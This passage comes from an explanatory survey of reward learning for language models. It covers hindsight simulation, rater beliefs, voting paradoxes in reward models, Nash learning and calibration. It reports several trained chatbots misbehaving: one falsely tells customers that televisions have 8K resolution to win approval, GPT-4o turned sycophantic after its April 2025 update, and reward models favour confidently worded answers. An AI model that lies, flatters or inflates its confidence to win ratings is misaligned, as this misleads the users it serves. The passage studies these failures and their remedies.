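| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
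| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, nearly every customer was delighted, yet at least 71% must have bought something unsuitable, since no outcome scores below −1. In one conversation, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when none of the three did. The policy trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them had it.

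The method works because the chatbot's claims can influence what the customer buys but not what the simulation shows about the product. Even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to lie, provided the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. That would explain why the smaller model was nearly as useful as the larger one.

Liang and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO. Immediate feedback again produced high satisfaction (0.95) and negative utility (−0.51), and hindsight feedback again raised utility, this time to 0.18. Under immediate feedback, the PPO policy had significantly lower utility than the DPO policy. PPO may have optimized the flawed signal more strongly because it could keep generating and scoring new replies.

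The evidence from real customers comes only from DPO, in a study with 200 people. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The chatbot trained with hindsight was rated 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterward, and regret was 23%, compared with 64% for the other chatbot. Because the initial ratings were almost the same, a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

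A simulator can easily check a television's resolution, but the effects of advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear and would be much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

### What raters expect the agent to do next

A rater may see everything in a clip and still misjudge what the agent would do afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks of the car as an expert driver prefers the clip of the cliff road. If the trained car drives less well than an expert, it may go over the edge.

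They model a rater who values each action by what would follow if the agent then behaved as the rater imagines. For a simple agent that obeys noiseless preferences exactly, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the agent's average return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgment.

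Dandekar and colleagues then simulated agents crossing a grid with cliffs. Some agents made random moves part of the time, and simulated raters either allowed for that or assumed perfect control:

| Share of random moves | Return if raters assume none | Return if raters assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

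Accurate beliefs about how often an agent moved at random helped with the two agents that did so most, but not with the one that made 10% random moves. Underestimating an agent could also lower its return, which fell from 7.92 to 3.47 when raters assumed 50% random moves from an agent that made none. The agents learned through Contrastive Preference Learning, which has no separate reward model, so the experiment didn't involve PPO.

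In one study, one group of people watched a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then compared the same clips of legal driving. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often ($p = 0.015$, 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

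These raters' preferences were reasonable given what they believed about the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the agent's current behavior, and they warn that a developer could also pick flattering samples to influence the labels.

### Reading behavior as a choice

People reveal preferences in many ways besides comparing outputs. They click on things, press a thumbs-up button, interrupt a robot or keep using a product. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to treat all of this as evidence of the same kind. Whatever a person did, they chose it from a set of options $C$, and better options were more likely:

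$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\alpha\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\alpha\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The function $\psi$, called the grounding, maps each option to something with a reward, such as a course of action by the robot. When the options are two clips and $\alpha=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen to stop it rather than let it carry on, so the robot can infer that its plan was worse than standing still. If someone tells it "Do not go into the water", standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still could have told it not to move, so they probably want something else.

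A thumbs-up has a less obvious meaning. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished an agent based on how its performance compared with their expectations. A thumbs-up then means that the response was better than the behavior the person expected. Suppose a response is worth 2 points. With $\alpha=1$, users who expected 1 point approve of it 73% of the time, and users who expected 3 approve of it 27% of the time. A reward model that took the thumbs as direct measures of quality would attribute this gap to the responses, even though they were identical.

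Clicks and continued use raise similar problems. People click on a headline before reading the article, so a click is evidence that they wanted what the headline promised. Continued use is good evidence of satisfaction when the user could easily leave, but an employee whose company pays for only one chatbot may keep using it even if they dislike it.

### When the options are guessed wrongly

A comparison screen shows the rater both options, and the system can record them. With most other behavior, the designer has to guess what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

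Suppose the robot starts out thinking two theories are equally likely: the flashy pack is worth 2 points more to the shopper than the other pack, or 2 points less. With $\alpha=1$, one purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability of the first theory to 88%, and five purchases raise the odds in its favor to about 22,000 to 1. But if the shopper never noticed the other pack, they would have bought the flashy one under either theory, so the robot should still consider the two equally likely.

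Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in small simulated worlds, where a robot watched a person's route and inferred how much they disliked lava. The robot used exact Bayesian inference, not PPO. Most wrong guesses didn't change what it did. When the person's actual set of options and the robot's guess at that set both contained the best option, the robot tended to be overconfident if its set was too small and underconfident if it was too large. These two errors were symmetric, so their effects on performance canceled on average.

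The worst results came when the robot thought the person had an excellent option that they didn't have, and overlooked some of the options they did have. In the extreme case, the robot believes the person picked the worst option available and infers the opposite of what they want. In one test, a small misunderstanding was enough to make the robot badly wrong about the simulated person's preferences. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava, but the robot assumed they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava.

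A robot that is wrong about which options a person had can detect the mistake if the person chooses one it had ruled out. Otherwise, the wrong set of options fits the data and the error goes undetected. An assistance game would carry the same risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

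OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI had said in its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

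This resembles Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers in ways that harmed them. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the thumbs signal alone, so that signal's contribution to the problem is unknown. The company also does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or give the weights of the signals. The episode is therefore evidence about using casual ratings as a reward, and only indirectly about PPO.

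The checks before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used the model. The results were favorable, as one would expect if the model had learned to win approval. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

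## When people disagree or their preferences form cycles

Raters who see everything and judge carefully can still produce inconsistent data, because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity. Others are the criterion the rater was told to apply and the day of the week.

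They give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. It could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. The mention then adds 9.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. The reward model therefore learns to score that answer higher, although no rater made a mistake.

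### How a reward model counts votes

With two responses, the one that more raters prefer gets the higher score. With three or more, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the shares of comparisons that each response wins:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
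| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest total. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by this total, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The training loss is lowest when the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to the wins it actually had:

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

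A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as the totals. In this example, the best fit puts B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. The model therefore predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, though B actually wins 40%. More labels from the same population won't correct this. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model free to give each response any score, so a real network will only roughly match the Borda count.

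PPO then makes the policy strongly favor B, despite its small lead. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ideal policy writes B about 450 times as often as A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the same example with five raters in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, and conclude that fully optimized RLHF would always produce the response called B here.

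This result goes against the 60% who prefer A, but it may not be wrong, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But the Borda winner can also be worse on average. In a variant by Siththaranjan and colleagues, A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, while B is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the others. A third response is worth 2 points to everyone. A wins every head-to-head vote and has an average value of 6, compared with 2.8 for B, but B has the higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value if raters' opinions vary independently and in the same way for every response.

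The result also depends on which responses the developer compares. Without C, A would win 60 to 40, so B wins only because the data include a response that nobody puts first. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit people's preferences exactly, the learned reward depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. If A and B are equally common in the example, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. After PPO, the policy would almost never write C, so a new reward model trained on comparisons of that policy's responses would rank A first.

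Raters can exploit this too. If a little over a third of the majority pretended to prefer C to B, their labels would look sincere, but B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences is implicitly a rule for making collective decisions. Developers of a reward model have therefore chosen a voting rule, even if unintentionally.

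### Cycles that no score can express

Suppose the raters fall into three equal groups, which rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. As with one rater's circular preferences, no set of scores can agree with all three majorities. Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences form no cycle. The result doesn't depend on how scores are turned into probabilities, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model wouldn't help.

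With three equal groups, the scores are again equal and give PPO no signal to change how often the policy writes each response. If the groups are 34%, 33% and 33%, A's total is 1.01, B's is 1.00 and C's is 0.99. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal policy comes to write only A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. A tiny change in the mix of raters could make it write only B instead.

It is unclear how common cycles are in real preference data. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They also proved that with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. But that proof assumes each person's ranking is drawn at random, with no response overwhelmingly more likely than another to rank high. This assumption doesn't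 always hold, since real raters agree that a clear answer is better than gibberish. A cycle among many responses may also involve only mediocre ones that a trained policy would rarely write.

A single chooser can produce cycles in the same way as a group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines language models that repeatedly choose between the same items and sometimes form cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It explains these cycles as a mixture of several orderings, each of them consistent. A person who puts accuracy first on some days and brevity first on others might do the same, though the paper did not study people.

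A network that takes both responses as input together can learn a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses test data built from UltraFeedback in which three responses form a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and a fourth beats them all. Models that predict preferences between pairs first learned to recognize the fourth response, which brought their accuracy to 75%, and then learned the cycle, which brought it toward 100%. A version with too few internal dimensions never learned the cycle. Because the researchers constructed these cycles, the test shows that such models can represent them but doesn't show that people's choices contain many.

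### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In the simpler version, the network gives response $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices. Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, this spread reflects differences among raters, so unlimited labels wouldn't remove it.

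Win-or-lose labels can reveal the spread of a response's scores because a divisive response has similar results against good and bad rivals. In the 60-40 example, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, although B always beats C. A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce that pattern. Giving A a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 100, and B and C means of 0 and −1 with standard deviations of 0.1, fits all three results almost exactly. Ranking by the mean would then favor A, the majority's choice, while ranking by the bottom 1% of each distribution would favor B, which nobody strongly dislikes.

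The main experiment used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

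| Reward model | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread | Bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores | Bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model gives a probability to each of ten possible scores, so it can represent a population split into two camps. Scoring responses by the low end of this distribution reduced the number of cases where the harmful response scored higher from 47 with the standard model to 25, but lowered accuracy by two points. A standard model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

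The models could also be used to detect that the data mixed two criteria. In the version with a mean and spread, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the labels were only about helpfulness and 77% when they were only about harmlessness, but only 53% when the data included both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy. PPO could use a value from the bottom of the distribution as its reward, since that is a single number, but it would face the usual problem that the estimate may be wrong for text unlike the training data. A rule based on the worst 1% also gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes a response most. This is useful when the objection is that the response helps someone commit a crime, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be harmful when a small group has extreme views.

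### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues do away with the single score. Their preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response, and the one people prefer wins. Because the game is symmetric, no rival can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time on average.

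In each training step, the policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response wins, and the algorithm makes that response more likely if the chance is above one half and less likely if it is below. A KL penalty applies, as in RLHF. If the policy always plays against its current self, it can keep cycling, learning C to beat A, then B to beat C. The version called Nash-MD instead uses a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent. Munos and colleagues proved that an idealized form of this algorithm converges to the equilibrium.

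Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always writes A under the 60-40 rankings. Under the 34-33-33 cycle, it writes A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, the policy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others.

Nash learning therefore protects minorities only in some cases. Under Nash learning, the 40% who rank A last would get A every time, whereas the Borda count gives them their favorite. In the Pell Grant example, Nash learning and RLHF would both produce the answer the richer majority prefers. Even in a cycle, mixing doesn't tailor responses to individual users. The mixture and a policy that always wrote A would each give about a third of users their favorite and another third their last choice, but the mixture would spread the good and bad results over all three groups.

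Munos and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries, with a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. They tested six Nash-MD policies that differed in how the opponent was blended. The best won 59.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy, and the other five won between 28% and 56%. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model won 15%. The preference model was slightly more accurate than the reward model, at about 78% compared with 76%, which could account for some of the best policy's lead.

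Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that one method is superior. They trained both policies with a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, though they mention PPO as a possible replacement. Evaluation by a single AI judge also can't show whether a policy serves people who disagree.

The theoretical case is stronger. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a method's average value to users can fall below the best achievable. They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values multiplied by a constant $k$. At $k=5$, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time.

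In the worst case, the best achievable average is about $k/2$ times the average under Nash learning, so at $k=5$ some populations would get only about 40% of the best possible average. No method can guarantee a better ratio if each user supplies only one comparison. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about $k$ without a KL limit and can grow exponentially in $k$ with one. These results assume that PPO finds the exact optimum. They also describe the least favorable populations, so the gap on ordinary data could be much smaller.

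### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every rater $j$ a trust value $\alpha_j$ and learn it together with the reward:

$$P_j(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_j(r_a-r_b)\big)$$

A positive value means the rater tends to agree with the learned reward. A value near zero means the choices look random, so they have little effect. A negative value means the rater consistently chooses the response with the lower reward, so the model learns from the opposite of each choice.

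The formula is ambiguous because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether the raters with positive trust values or those with negative ones are right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero everywhere. The larger group of raters then determines the direction of the first updates, after which the trust values diverge.

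In simulations with ten raters, this method recovered the right reward about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When most raters were adversarial, it inverted the honest raters' preferences and learned the reverse of the right reward.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots on preferences from four raters, one of whom always preferred the worse clip. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME, the filter for suspect labels, succeeded about half as often as their method, and plain PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. All of these agents used soft actor-critic, not PPO. The method changes only the reward model's loss, so it could also supply rewards to PPO, but they didn't test that.

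A consistently adversarial rater can be more useful than a random one. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversarial one, a walking robot had a return of 533 after 500 comparisons. Replacing the adversarial rater with a third random one reduced the return to 263.

For language models, *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less weight. In the simplest version of this idea, a rater is right with probability $q$, and the current model gives the recorded choice a probability $p$. By Bayes' rule, the label is correct with probability

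$$\frac{qp}{qp+(1-q)(1-p)}$$

If a rater who is right 80% of the time makes a choice that the model gave a 10% chance, the label counts for only 0.31 of a vote. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose by up to 7.0% over the standard versions of DPO and three related methods, all of which train without PPO.

### Careless or dissenting

All these reliability methods assume one right answer. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short responses and 40% always prefer long ones. An ordinary reward model gives short responses a reward lead of 0.41. Hosseini and colleagues' method can fit the data perfectly by trusting the first group and inverting the second group's votes, so that every vote for a long response counts as a vote for a short one. The raters would then look unanimous, and nothing in the data would limit the lead. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenting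 source "could override valid preferences".

Giving less weight to disputed comparisons is milder but has a similar effect. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, argue that treating contested pairs like unanimous ones makes a model overfit to inconsistent labels, and their method prioritizes pairs on which raters agree. In the 60-40 example, the only unanimous comparison is B against C. A developer who kept only that comparison would have no data about A, the response most people like best.

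Keeping every vote does little harm if the errors are random, because they leave the ranking intact. It does much more harm when some raters are consistently wrong and labels are scarce. Plain PEBBLE, for example, failed when one in four raters was adversarial. It is probably safer to give less weight to raters who contradict themselves than to those who only disagree with others.

Developers can rarely distinguish disagreement from labeling errors using anonymous choices, because a 60-40 vote could come from two groups with different preferences or from errors on 40% of the labels. Votes on other pairs can help. A unanimous vote for B over C, for example, would rule out a 40% error rate on every pair. But the errors might be concentrated on comparisons that involve A, as happens with structured noise.

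If developers know who gave each label, they can learn more by asking the same people again. If the slips are independent, two judgments of the same pair by one person would agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), whereas members of two fixed camps would always repeat their choice. This identifies careless raters, but it doesn't distinguish a dissenter from someone who has misread the instructions, because both will repeat their choices. To tell those two apart, developers need information beyond the choices, such as the rater's reasons, a record of the criterion each rater applied, or test questions with an agreed answer. Discussion can also help, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues.

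Choices also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both populations split 50-50 between A and B, but B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. If people always pick what they prefer, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

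If people waver more between options they value almost equally, their repeated choices can reveal how strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons of each pair by the same person would be enough to recover that person's values, up to a constant. A developer could also ask raters how much better one response is. Either way, the training data must include more than a single anonymous vote per pair, and someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's strong preference against several people's weak ones.

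## Whether the trained model hedges or asks when a request is unclear

An assistant cannot learn from any dataset of past votes which of several reasonable things its current user wants. It can still cope if it notices that it is unsure and then says so or asks. But a model may be able to notice that it is unsure without being able to say so or ask.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 54 of the first group and 24 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets only 45 and 20 right, its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 13 points, or an expected calibration error of 0.13.

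A model that got 78 of the 100 right and gave every answer 78% confidence would also have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help find the wrong answers. A second measure, AUROC, tests for this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

"Confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer or a number that the model writes in its answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured the first kind on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4 assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

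According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Post-training included supervised examples as well as RLHF with PPO, so PPO may not be the only cause.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident because a reward for good answers, unlike the pretraining loss, doesn't favor accurate probabilities. Pretraining penalizes a network according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and these are the true chances that each is right. If the reward model scores A just 0.2 points higher and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A about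 95%, even though A's chance of being right is still 70%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. As this argument predicts, the pretrained version and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was fine-tuned and then trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. PPO with a KL penalty has the same optimum as DPO, so it should have a similar effect, but the comparison didn't include PPO.

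### Why reward models favor confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied stated confidence and used PPO. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently preferred a response with a high score to the same response with a low score, even if it was the worse response of its pair. When they put the low score on the better response and the high score on the worse one, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than before.

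A policy trained on these rewards can get more reward by stating high confidence, whatever its answer. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward models presumably learned to favor confident wording in general and extrapolated to these scores.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on altered comparisons. Write $c$ for the response that raters chose and $d$ for the one they rejected, with "hi" or "lo" for the confidence attached. The new loss is

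$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(c,\text{hi})-r(c,\text{lo})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(d,\text{lo})-r(d,\text{hi})\big)$$

so high confidence raises the score of a good response and lowers the score of a bad one.

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence $s$, which runs from 0 to 1, scores the rest of the response as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

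$$R=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If the average is 1, a response that scores 3 earns 5 with full confidence, and one that scores −1 earns −3. With no confidence, both earn 1.

The researchers tested the policies on six sets of questions. These are the averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
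| Before PPO | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but here it slightly reduced the calibration error because accuracy rose by about three points. The third row, where calibration did get worse, is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. In that run, some training prompts requested a confidence score and the unmodified reward model scored the results, so its bias could directly affect the confidence the policy stated. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average error was 0.40 before and after ordinary PPO, 0.33 after PPO-M and 0.35 after PPO-C.

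Both remedies reduced overconfidence, but AUROC hardly changed. The policies mostly learned to state lower numbers, so a user would still have had little idea which answers to doubt. The design of PPO-C may be partly responsible, because its reward is linear in $s$ and the best confidence to state is therefore always 0 or 1. PPO-M has a different weakness, because a rejected response may be correct but have lost to a better one.

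### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the right answer is known, training can reward honest probabilities directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state an answer and a confidence $q$, and used the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

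$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]$$

which is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. With a 70% chance of being right, a model earns 0.49 by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 50% and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Under the usual reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, it would earn 0.70 whatever it stated. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every rule that rewards honest forecasts has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest 50-50 answer would earn $0.5+\ln 0.5$ on average, or about −0.19. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

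Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated sets:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Error, unrelated sets | AUROC, unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
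| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Here AUROC also improved, and it held up on unfamiliar questions, so the model had learned more than to state lower confidence. But an error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its own uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

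These runs used GRPO and scored answers against an answer key. PPO could maximize the same reward, but a preference model doesn't output a right-or-wrong label that could replace $c$. A request like "make it shorter" has no answer key until the user says which document they meant.

### Judging a reply by how the conversation ends

A reply that guesses what the user meant looks complete immediately, while a clarifying question is useful only after the user answers it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks which splitting tool the user wants and how to handle errors.

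An AI judge of helpfulness rated the first reply, a program, above the second, a question. Both replies scored zero on code tests, since the program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. The question scored much higher than the program only when the reward included the turns that followed.

CollabLLM therefore scores a reply by simulating what happens next. One language model plays a user with a hidden goal $g$, and the conversation runs on for a few turns. The reward for reply $m$ is the average over possible continuations $t$:

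$$R(m)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{success}(t,g)-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{length}(t),1)+\text{engagement}(t)\big]$$

The length term penalizes needless questions, and an AI judge scores engagement. This setup is close to the plan Laidlaw and colleagues sketched for turning chatbot training into an assistance game.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways. In the table, document quality is similarity to a target article on a scale of 0 to 100:

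| Model | Documents | Programs that pass | Math answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Untrained, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the best simulated conversations | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Same, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

PPO improved on the fine-tuned model it started from in two of three tasks. This was a better result than in the Minecraft game, where PPO had no pretrained language model to build on. The policies also scored higher for engagement, but this is weaker evidence because they were rewarded directly for engagement.

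The experiment did not use a preference model learned from human choices, so the result shows that PPO can train a model to ask useful questions when the reward covers the whole conversation. It also supports the view that scoring single replies is what discourages such questions.

In a study of 201 people who each wrote a document with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

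Wu and colleagues also tested whether the habit of asking for clarification carried over to a new task. They took the version trained on coding with online DPO and gave it questions about a conversation, some of them ambiguous. It asked on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the model before this training and 15% and 4% for GPT-4o.

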